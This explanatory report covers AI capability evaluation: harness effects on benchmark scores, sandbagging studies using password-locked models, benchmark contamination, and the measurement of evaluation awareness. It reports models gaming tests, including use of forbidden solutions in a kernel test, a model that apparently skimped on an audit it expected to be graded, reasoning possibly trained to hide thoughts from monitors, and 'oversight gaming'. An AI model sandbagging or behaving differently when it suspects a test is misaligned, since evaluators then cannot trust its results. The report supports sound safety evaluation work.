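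| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with the Provider Adapter harness and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

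### The model or the system?

It isn't obvious whether the ability to solve 99.9 per cent of ARC-AGI-3 belongs to Astra or to Astra combined with the adapter. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the score to the model. TNW's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, credits it to the adapter. ARC Prize regards scores from the Standard harness and the adapter as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its own developer built for it.

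Harding and Sharadin would accept either description, because they think the boundary between a model and its background conditions is largely a convention. But the dictionary example suggests a way to choose. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter contains no rules or solutions for the games. It lets Astra keep what it has worked out, much as a person remembers earlier moves. The higher score is therefore good evidence that the model itself can figure out how the games work, and the lower score shows how much worse it does when it has to decide what to write down. If programmers had put a maze-solving program into the harness, they would have supplied part of the ability, and more of the credit would belong to the system.

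The distinction is less clear when a model builds its own tools. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who took the test had no such help.

Models should be compared under the same conditions. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7 per cent on the same harness. But an agency that wants to know what an attacker could do should care more about the strongest system the attacker could build, whether its performance comes from the model or the harness.

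### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

When better elicitation raises a model's score, the evaluator still doesn't know how much ability remains hidden. A model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Researchers need models whose true ability they know to find out how much elicitation misses.

Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by locking abilities behind a password. They trained a capable model on a strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password and on a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The finished model performed well with the password and poorly without it. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without using the password and compared the result with the known ceiling. They tested programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

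Fine-tuning, or further training, worked well when the researchers had good examples. On tasks that required long answers, a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Recovery on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked others, and training on one kind of task could unlock another even when the two had different passwords.

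Poor examples recovered less of the locked models' ability, however many the researchers used. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic tried to bring out Claude 3's abilities by training it on answers from an earlier Claude. The same problem will arise whenever a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people or models that supply the examples.

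The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to recognise right answers but no good examples. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct solutions. The method recovered most of the ability on programming and code criticism but did worse on mathematics. Without the password, the locked model imitated a very weak mathematician, so it rarely produced a correct solution for training to reinforce.

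A method that recovers an ability from one locked model may fail on another. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) includes experiments on two versions of the same base model, Mistral. One was locked with a password and the other with circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of certain material.

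| Elicitation method | Accuracy, password lock | Accuracy, circuit-breaking lock |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2% | 58.4% |
| The paper's own method, which edits the network | 52.3% | 57.1% |

Fine-tuning the password-locked model produced about half the accuracy that five worked examples did. On the other model, the same five examples missed more than half of what fine-tuning revealed. Using several methods and keeping the best result is safer than trusting any one of them.

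*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a method without fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities as well as fine-tuning did on eleven password-locked models. On locked models that another team had released, the method recovered 99 and 94 per cent of the hidden ability in two versions of Mistral, but only 44 per cent in Gemma-2-9B.

These experiments give a rough estimate of e, but the estimate may be too high for abilities that nobody hid on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong behaviour into their models shortly before locking it, which may have made it unusually easy to bring out. In a separate experiment with very small models, those that had learned the locked behaviour from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

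When fine-tuning on thousands of examples improves an ordinary model's performance, the evaluator can't always tell whether the model already had the ability or learned it from the examples.

### What a test measures

Passing a test shows that a model can pass that test. Whether it shows anything more depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well the test measures the capability it is named for.

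Gekker and colleagues use a test of vulnerability research, the skill of finding security weaknesses in software, to illustrate the problem. The model receives code that contains a weakness and passes if it uses the weakness to obtain hidden information. If the weakness appeared in the training data, the model may remember it. If the weakness is more recent, the model may find a description of it online. In both cases the model has shown that it can exploit a known weakness, but not that it can discover a new one. Cutting off internet access would prevent the search but make the test less realistic, because real attackers can go online.

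Models can also take shortcuts or break the rules. BERT took a shortcut when it relied on words shared between the premise and the conclusion, and METR counts some runs as cheating. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 consistently used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel-optimisation test. An evaluator who looked only at the speed of the finished program would have missed this.

Even a legitimate, nearly perfect score supports only a limited conclusion. ARC Prize regards Astra's results as a major advance but doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the work people do lacks.

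### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, had flaws that could make a model look worse or better than it was. Its 500 problems come from real open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of a bug, and passes if its fix satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI built this version in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older collection and remove the defective ones.

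In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many defects had survived. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests would work only if the repair included a function named "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned.
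- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description hadn't requested. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had various other flaws.

A model that fails such a problem may still have repaired the fault correctly. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16 per cent of the test. If models could pass none of them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so flawed problems may account for most of the remaining failures. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because o3 had trouble with them, so the share of flawed problems in the rest of the test is probably lower.

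The audit also found undeserved passes. GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added this parameter at about version 4.1, which suggests that the later code or its release notes were in the model's training data. The presence of test problems or their answers in training data is called contamination.

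To see how common contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the description and the repair of a problem when given little more than its identification number. GPT-5 could see the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used a separate model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

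This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from having seen them. A model may remember one fix and still be able to work out others. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may also have had a strategic reason to abandon the test, since contamination can make rival models look better. Independent audits would be useful for that reason, though anyone can check the flawed problems that OpenAI published.

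OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later found it defective too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the test's problems are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some problems have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so weak that an incomplete repair can pass. Human reviewers judged 34.1 per cent of the problems to be broken, and for 9.4 per cent of all problems the most common complaint was weak tests. That leaves about 25 per cent with other flaws, most of which should make a problem harder to pass. The best model failed fewer than 20 per cent of all problems, with a score of 80.3 per cent, so it must have passed some of that 25 per cent, whether through good guesses, through memory, or because the reviewers were too severe.

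A model could fail a repair task because the test is faulty, or pass one because it remembers the answer. The developer can reduce the risk of such contamination by writing new, private tasks. Having engineers read a sample of both the passing and the failing repairs would help to catch other problems, such as faulty tests.

### Arguing from "not observed" to "not able"

Developers sometimes have to justify the claim that a model can't do something dangerous, even though no number of failed tests proves it. Evaluators can strengthen the argument in several ways, each of which relies on its own assumptions.

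If a model fails an easier proxy test that any model capable of the real task would certainly pass, it can't do the real task. Anthropic has tested whether its models could replace an entry-level researcher by giving them scaled-down versions of its own research projects. A model that couldn't do most of these wouldn't meet the standard for the job, so Anthropic set a deliberately low threshold of 0.6 and treated any score below it as strong evidence of inability. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124, so the test could no longer rule out that it could do a researcher's job. The score didn't show that it could, because real projects are longer and less clearly defined.

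This argument assumes that a model must be able to do the easier task to do the harder one, which is less certain for AI models than for people. For example, a checkpoint might fail small formatting tasks and still repair a serious fault. The argument also assumes that the evaluator's elicitation was good enough for the easier task, though this is a weaker requirement than perfect elicitation on the harder one.

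Evaluators can also leave a safety margin between the observed score and the cut score. Suppose better elicitation has never raised an earlier checkpoint's score by more than 25 percentage points. The third checkpoint, at 45 per cent, would then reach at most 70, below the cut score of 75. A checkpoint at 55 per cent might reach 80, so the developer couldn't rule out the capability.

Anthropic builds several kinds of margin into its assessments. It tests many snapshots from a training run, including some without safety training, and counts the best score. When it asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, it told them to allow for three months of improvements in scaffolding and tools.

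A margin is reliable only if there is good evidence for its size, and past gains may be a poor guide to future ones. AISI found that newer models benefit more from extra computing than older ones, so a margin based on older models may be too small. An evaluator who had assumed that a new scaffold could improve the kernel result by at most half would have expected no more than a 285-fold speedup from Opus 4.6, but it achieved a 427-fold speedup.

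When a model fails a test, evaluators can treat the result as temporary and repeat the test when tools improve. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that a measured limitation is evidence about one model on one date, while a measured capability doesn't go out of date in the same way because later models add to it. This is more true of the field as a whole than of any single task. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test, so successes need retesting too.

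AISI is also trying to work out how large a computing budget a test needs by checking whether a model's results have stopped improving as the budget grows. A plateau is better evidence of inability than a single low score, but it may apply only to one harness. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra's score rose by 16 points between medium and high effort, then by less than 5 points at each of the next two levels. An evaluator who saw only those results might have concluded that the model was approaching its limit at a little over 60 per cent, although it could reach 99.9 per cent in a different harness.

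Retesting is useful only if someone can still act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it after a worrying test, but once the company has published the model's parameters, it can't take them back, and other people can keep improving the scaffolds around the model.

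## How is situational awareness measured, and does it grow by degrees?

A developer who draws conclusions from a test assumes that the model would behave much the same way outside it. That assumption may fail if the model can tell it is being tested. Evaluators therefore want to know how well models understand their own situation, and since 2023 they have tried several ways to measure this.

### The parts of situational awareness

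*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) splits a model's situational awareness into three parts: knowing facts about itself, recognising its present circumstances, and acting on both. For example, a prompt might ask for a reply in German from an AI and in English from anyone else. A model that replies in German has acted on a fact about itself. Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell tests from real use, is part of recognising circumstances.

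Researchers judge situational awareness from a model's answers and from activity inside its network. Neither kind of evidence shows whether the model is conscious.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, give a stricter definition. A situationally aware model knows in technical detail how developers train, test and release models like it, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. To explain the last condition, they imagine that Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper story about Brad Pitt. He learns facts about the actor without realising that he is the actor, so if the story says that Brad Pitt needs daily medication, he won't go looking for it. He lacks what philosophers call self-locating knowledge. A model might likewise know a lot about safety tests for language models without ever applying that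 knowledge to the prompt it is given.

### Using facts learned in training

Berglund and colleagues believed that models like GPT-3 had weak situational awareness at best, so they measured a simpler ability that situational awareness would probably require. They called it out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts from training that the prompt doesn't mention. For example, a model would need this ability to recall a paper about a safety test and work out from it how to pass the test.

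Researchers trained GPT-3 further on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. According to one description, a chatbot named Pangolin answers in German, but the training data contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. The researchers then asked GPT-3 an ordinary question in English and told it to reply as Pangolin. GPT-3 could succeed only by remembering the description and acting on it, without first writing out any reasoning.

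When the training data repeated each description in the same words, the largest GPT-3 model got at most 6 per cent of answers right across the seven chatbots, compared with 2 per cent before the training. The researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, the score rose to 17 per cent. Larger models did better than smaller ones in both families tested, GPT-3 and LLaMA. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts. The best score on this version was 9 per cent.

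Even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot did, so they would have scored about as well as the large models on a quiz about the chatbots. But they did worse than the large models when tested on using those facts to behave as the chatbots did.

Another experiment showed how such facts could help a model exploit a flaw in a test. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small LLaMA model to write film reviews as Pangolin. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and a reply in German earned 10 more, though the prompt never mentioned German. Models already trained on text about Pangolin soon switched to German and earned about 9.2 points on average, while the others never found the German bonus and earned just under 1.

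These tasks are artificial, and Berglund and colleagues warn that even a score near 100 per cent wouldn't show a dangerous level of situational awareness. They chose out-of-context reasoning partly because they wanted an ability that improves smoothly with model size and could help with forecasting. Performance did improve with size, but a forecast based on size alone would have missed the effect of paraphrasing the training data, which took the same model from almost complete failure to some success.

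### Questions about the model and its circumstances

In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which tests situational awareness more directly. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), SAD's tasks include reporting facts about oneself, recognising one's own writing, identifying the context of a prompt, and following instructions that depend on self-knowledge. In one item, the model must choose whether it could persuade somebody by writing thoughtful replies or by relying on charm and beauty. In another, it reads a piece of text and judges whether its answer would probably be used in an evaluation.

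*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapted several of these tasks and compared 18 models with 36 people (engineers, doctoral students and high-school students). The median model did better than the people at identifying which stage of a model's life, such as testing or deployment, a text came from. People in a pilot study recognised their own writing so easily that the researchers set the human score for that task at 100 per cent.

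Human scores are an odd standard for the question about stages. Few people have read enough benchmark questions and chatbot conversations to tell them apart, whereas a model may have trained on large amounts of both. A model that outscores people at this task doesn't necessarily know more about its own situation than they know about theirs.

### Telling tests from real use

Joe Needham and colleagues built a larger test of evaluation awareness in 2025. It contained 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). Needham's team asked nine leading models to say which ones came from tests. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

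These scores are areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Suppose a model gives three test transcripts suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three real ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The test transcript has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of a test transcript and a real one, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. If a question raises every suspicion score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and so does the AUROC.

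A model with a high AUROC can still be wrong most of the time when it suspects a test, if tests are rare. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of tests and 20 per cent of real conversations. Its suspicions are correct 80 per cent of the time if half of all conversations are tests, but only about 4 per cent of the time if one in a hundred is.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) note in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that Needham's team found a strong correlation between the models' judgements and people's. Signs of a test included testing terms, tools for submitting answers, and unusually formal exchanges. The correlation suggests that models often respond to signs of artificiality that people can also see, though it doesn't show whether models or people are more accurate.

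Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the commercial models, the newest from each company scored highest. OpenAI's three models scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83 in order of release, and Google's two scored 0.76 and 0.87. Opus is a larger model than Haiku as well as a newer one, so size may explain some of the difference between Anthropic's scores.

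The wording of the question made a large difference. The researchers kept four questions from Needham's test, added 16 of their own, and chose up to five for each model, using a sample of the transcripts to find the set that worked best. Using the same set for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, more than the gap between OpenAI's oldest and newest models. GPT-5.4 almost never identified items from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the likely motive behind them, but it usually did when asked where they came from. One of the two benchmarks was GDPval, whose tasks resemble real professional work. Such a task can look as if somebody needs the work done even when it obviously comes from a benchmark, so the two answers don't necessarily conflict.

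The choice of real conversations also affected the results. In one experiment, all six models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The identity of the model in the conversation accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in suspicion scores. The researchers could correct for some of this, but they had to rely on public transcripts, which may differ from the traffic a company receives.

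Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measure models' capability to recognise tests, but not their propensity to think about tests unprompted. They regard their scores as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. However, the scores would be too low if a model concealed its suspicions, and nobody has verified that the models answer honestly.

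### Reading the distinction inside the network

Nguyen and colleagues avoided relying on a model's answers by examining activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. For one set of examples, they asked whether the model was aware that it was in an evaluation, and supplied the answer "yes" in one copy of the prompt and "no" in the other. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each answer and subtracted one average from the other:

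v = average activation for "yes" − average activation for "no"

They scaled v to length 1 and used it as a linear probe. To score a new prompt, they took the dot product of v with each token's activation and averaged the results. A higher score means the activations lie further in the "yes" direction.

The researchers built probes in this way from six sets of examples and picked the best layer for each. On SAD items, the probes had AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.83. The probe built from the yes-or-no question scored 0.82, compared with 0.52 for a random direction and 0.58 for prompt length alone, so it detected more than length. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the layers using the same SAD items.

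The probe also mistook some real users' mathematics questions for tests because they looked like benchmark questions. When the researchers applied it to existing tests of deception, it classed every prompt in one of them as a test, but only 37 per cent of those in another, which described realistic situations briefly.

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but the model may not use it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared probes with what six open models wrote. In every model, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. The researchers then had each model answer 1,000 questions from an honesty test three times, and used GPT-5.4 to rate whether each answer showed awareness of being tested. For every model, at least 93.9 per cent of answers showed no such awareness. Prompts with a stronger internal signal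 were hardly more likely to lead to answers that showed this awareness. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was weaker than a random direction could produce.

Heidari and colleagues also tested the Olmo 3 models at successive stages of training. In the base model, which had only learned to predict text, the probe could already separate tests from real use. Separation improved after fine-tuning on example conversations and then levelled off. But in the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that showed any sign of awareness kept rising, from 0.9 per cent in the base model to 3.4, 3.8 and 6.1 per cent at later stages. A developer who relied only on the probe would have concluded that awareness had stopped growing.

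### The dispute over model size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used Nguyen's method to find out whether larger models have a stronger internal signal. They report a power law across 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. If N is the number of parameters, their claim has the form

|AUROC − 0.5| = c × N^k

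where c and k are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in size would multiply the distance from chance by the same factor. Such a law could help developers predict the signal in models they have not yet trained.

The law can't hold indefinitely, because the distance from chance can never exceed 0.5. If the distance were 0.2 at 7 billion parameters and 0.3 at 70 billion, the law would predict 0.45 at 700 billion and an impossible 0.675 at 7 trillion.

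The evidence is also thin. The paper counts 15 models but names only ten outside the Qwen family, five of them from the Gemma 3 family. The researchers excluded Qwen from the main analysis because its results looked anomalous and earlier studies had found benchmark questions in its training data. Their appendix shows that Qwen's signal did not increase with size, which contradicts the law.

Taking the distance from 0.5 also rewards a probe for ranking examples in the wrong order. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, list AUROCs for nearly every layer of six models. In Phi-3 Medium, the highest AUROC is 0.73, which is 0.23 above chance, but some layers have an AUROC of 0.22, which is 0.28 below chance. At those layers, the probe usually ranks real conversations as more test-like than tests, yet the absolute distance would count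 this as the model's strongest evaluation awareness.

Manek (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2 in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. He also asked each model directly whether the same 400 SAD items came from tests or real use, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Model | Best probe AUROC | Position of best layer (0% = start of network) | Accuracy when asked |
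|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 33% | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 96% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.79 | 97% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.69 | 56% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.75 | 2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.73 | 3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.76 | 89% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.66 | 98% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.59 | 30% | 50.7% |

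With 200 items of each kind, an AUROC near 0.7 is uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction. The difference between the two largest Qwen models could therefore be due to chance, but the drop from 0.79 to 0.69 is harder to explain that way, and Gemma 2's decline is larger. To check whether the models had memorised the SAD items, Manek gave them the first 60 per cent of a question and compared their continuations with the real endings. The overlap was low in every family, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen from this test.

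The table shows that bigger models don't always have a stronger signal, but it doesn't show that size is irrelevant. In Singh and Chaudhary's tables, the best AUROC in Gemma 3 rises from 0.61 to 0.75 to 0.79 as the model grows from 1 to 4 to 12 billion parameters, so two generations of Gemma show opposite trends. The accuracy figures may also reflect poor elicitation. Manek asked every model the same question, and the *EvalDetectBench* results suggest that a different question might have brought out more of Gemma 2 27B's ability.

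Manek emphasises the position of the signal, which moves from late layers in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models to early layers in the larger ones. He cautiously suggests that larger models represent the context of a prompt earlier and more abstractly. The most extreme case, Qwen 2.5 14B, has another possible explanation. Its best layer is the first of 48, and Manek measured activations before that layer had combined information from different words. A signal at that point can reflect which words a prompt contains but not how they fit together, so it may reveal more about the vocabulary of test questions than about the model's understanding of its situation.

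### From format to context

Singh and Chaudhary studied both how and how often models recognise tests. They gave six models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, prompts from tests and from real use, and asked them to reason step by step about which kind each prompt was. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, then sorted the reasons into types. Some concerned format, such as a list of multiple-choice options, or artificial details, such as a city named "Exampleville". Others involved recognising a known benchmark or working out the purpose of the prompt.

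| Model | Format or artificial details | Known benchmark or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 96.0% | 1.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 94.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 69.5% | 16.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 66.0% | 32.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60.0% | 37.0% |

The larger models gave new kinds of reasons but still relied mainly on format, so the table shows no clean switch from one method to the other. This resembles the overlapping strategies Siegler found in children's arithmetic.

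A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Singh and Chaudhary also measured how much each token contributed to the verdict in the two Phi-3 models. The most influential 5 per cent of tokens accounted for about 70 per cent of the total effect in Phi-3 Mini and about 45 per cent in Phi-3 Medium, which fits the idea that the larger model uses more of the prompt.

The results were less consistent when the researchers rewrote the prompts to remove signs of a test and make each one sound like a request from someone at work. This changed the verdict on 59.5 per cent of prompts for Phi-3 Mini and 48 per cent for Phi-3 Medium, as expected if the larger model depends less on format. But for the Gemma 3 models, in order of size, the figures were 46.5, 56 and 40.5 per cent, so reliance on format didn't fall steadily.

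The shift also combines two different changes. Of the 32.5 per cent for Gemma 3 12B, 15 points came from recognising known benchmarks, which may show only that the model had seen them in training. The other 17.5 points came from reasoning about the purpose of the prompt, which is closer to what most people mean by situational awareness. The study covered only small models, so the trend may not continue in models many times larger.

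### One score for several abilities

AwarenessBench combines 15 abilities into one score by averaging them within four categories and then averaging the categories. The 18 models scored between 45.8 and 66.1 out of 100, and larger and more advanced models tended to do better. But the single score hides the fact that models with higher scores tended to do worse on two of the abilities: listing exactly which facts they had used to solve a problem, and answering personal questions consistently, such as naming the same favourite ice cream flavour each time.

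The second result may not be a weakness in self-knowledge, because a language model has never eaten ice cream and has no correct flavour to name. The categories are also unusual, since the one labelled "situational awareness" includes planning and reasoning about causes, while most questions about the model itself are in a separate category. The benchmark measures success at these tasks. Li, Xu and colleagues offer their score as a practical stand-in for consciousness, but they also advise telling the public that current models are not conscious.

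Averages are especially misleading when a task requires several abilities. Suppose one model scores 95 per cent on facts about itself, 95 per cent on recognising its circumstances and 20 per cent on acting on them, while another scores 70 per cent on all three. Both average 70 per cent. If a task needs all three abilities and the three abilities are independent, the first model will succeed about 18 per cent of the time and the second about 34 per cent. Berglund's smallest models were similarly unbalanced: they could describe a chatbot well but rarely behaved like it.

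Separate scores are also more useful because people need them for different purposes. A company that runs a customer service chatbot may care most that the model doesn't promise to phone someone when it can't. An evaluator worried about distorted test results needs to know how well the model can tell when it is being tested.

The best evidence for gradual growth comes from asking models whether they are being tested. On this measure, each company's newer models have mostly improved by a few hundredths to a little over a tenth of AUROC. Internal signals grow less regularly, and the cues that models use also seem to change. Two models with an AUROC of 0.8 might therefore respond differently when an evaluator rewrites a multiple-choice question as an email from a colleague. A model that had relied on the format could miss the test, while one that had worked out the question's purpose might still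 recognise it.

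## When should evaluators treat a model as situationally aware?

Suppose a developer tests how often a model deceives the people it works for, and the model does so in 10 of 1,000 simulated office tasks. If the model could tell that the tasks were simulated, 1 per cent may be a bad estimate of how often it would deceive real customers. Evaluators mostly need to know whether a model's awareness makes the results of a particular test a poor guide to real use, which depends on the test and the decision as well as on the model. They rarely need to settle whether the model understands its situation in general.

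### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

People use "evaluation awareness" to mean that a model recognises it is in a test, that it mentions this in its answer or written reasoning, or that it behaves differently because of it. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour.

AISI measured recognition and mentions separately in three Claude models. Anthropic published the results in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.6:

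| Model | Mentions being tested, unprompted | Picks the test out of a pair, when asked | Recognises a single test, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 72% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 80% | 45.5% |

An evaluator who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was the least aware of the three models, although it was the best at recognising AISI's tests. Training may widen this gap between what a model recognises and what it mentions. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic accidentally trained two later models in a way that penalised some of their written reasoning. This may have taught them to leave out thoughts that would look bad to a monitor.

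*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether it is being tested may make it suspect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the answer also doesn't reveal whether the model recognised the test during the task. The share of AISI's tests that Opus 4.6 recognised unprompted is therefore probably between 2.3 and 45.5 per cent.

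A model may also act on a belief that it never mentions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, describes an expense-auditing task in which one receipt broke several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count it twice. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, a tool that translates activations into short descriptions produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note. If the tool was right, the model expected someone to grade its work and did it worse as a result.

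OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines "metagaming" as a model reasoning in writing about how OpenAI will grade, reward or monitor it. It uses "oversight gaming" for cases where the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result.

### How far a test can understate bad behaviour

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much recognition could matter. Let f be the rate of bad behaviour in real use, and a the share of tests that the model recognises. If the model always behaves well in those tests and behaves as usual in the rest, the measured rate will be

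f × (1 − a)

The true rate is then 1/(1 − a) times the measured one.

| Share of tests recognised (a) | Measured rate if the true rate is 2% | True rate divided by measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.6% | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 10 |

The factor grows slowly at first and then very fast as a rises. It doubles when a rises from 0 to 0.5, and also when a rises from 0.9 to 0.95. The factor also depends heavily on how the evaluator estimates a. For Opus 4.6 in AISI's tests, using the rate of unprompted mentions gives a factor of 1.02, while using the rate of recognition when asked gives 1.83.

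The formula assumes that recognition always leads to good behaviour. If recognition does so in only a share s of the tests the model recognises, the measured rate is f × (1 − as). A model that recognises 90 per cent of tests but changes its behaviour in only a tenth of those has a factor of 1.1, while one that recognises 20 per cent and always changes its behaviour has a factor of 1.25.

It also assumes that the model never mistakes real use for a test. If a model recognises 90 per cent of tests, but also mistakes half of real cases for tests and behaves well in those, the factor is 5 instead of 10.

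Another assumption is that the model recognises dangerous scenarios no more often than harmless ones. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 office tasks are extreme, and the model would misbehave in half of them and in none of the other tasks. If it recognises 90 of the extreme tasks and no others, a is only 0.09, which implies a factor of 1.1. But the developer will find about 5 cases of bad behaviour instead of 50, so the real factor is 10. Evaluators should therefore estimate a separately for the scenarios in which bad behaviour is most likely.

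Finally, the tests that the model doesn't recognise have to resemble real use in other respects. If they are harder or more tempting than ordinary work, the measured rate may be too high even though the model recognises some of the tests.

How much awareness an evaluator can tolerate depends on the precision the decision requires. If a model behaves well in all 3,000 tests, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the measured rate of misbehaviour would stay below 0.1 per cent in further tests of the same kind. The developer can conclude that the true rate is below 1 per cent if the model recognises up to 90 per cent of the tests, and below 0.2 per cent if it recognises up to 50 per cent. To conclude that the true rate is below 0.1 per cent, the developer needs the model to recognise none of them.

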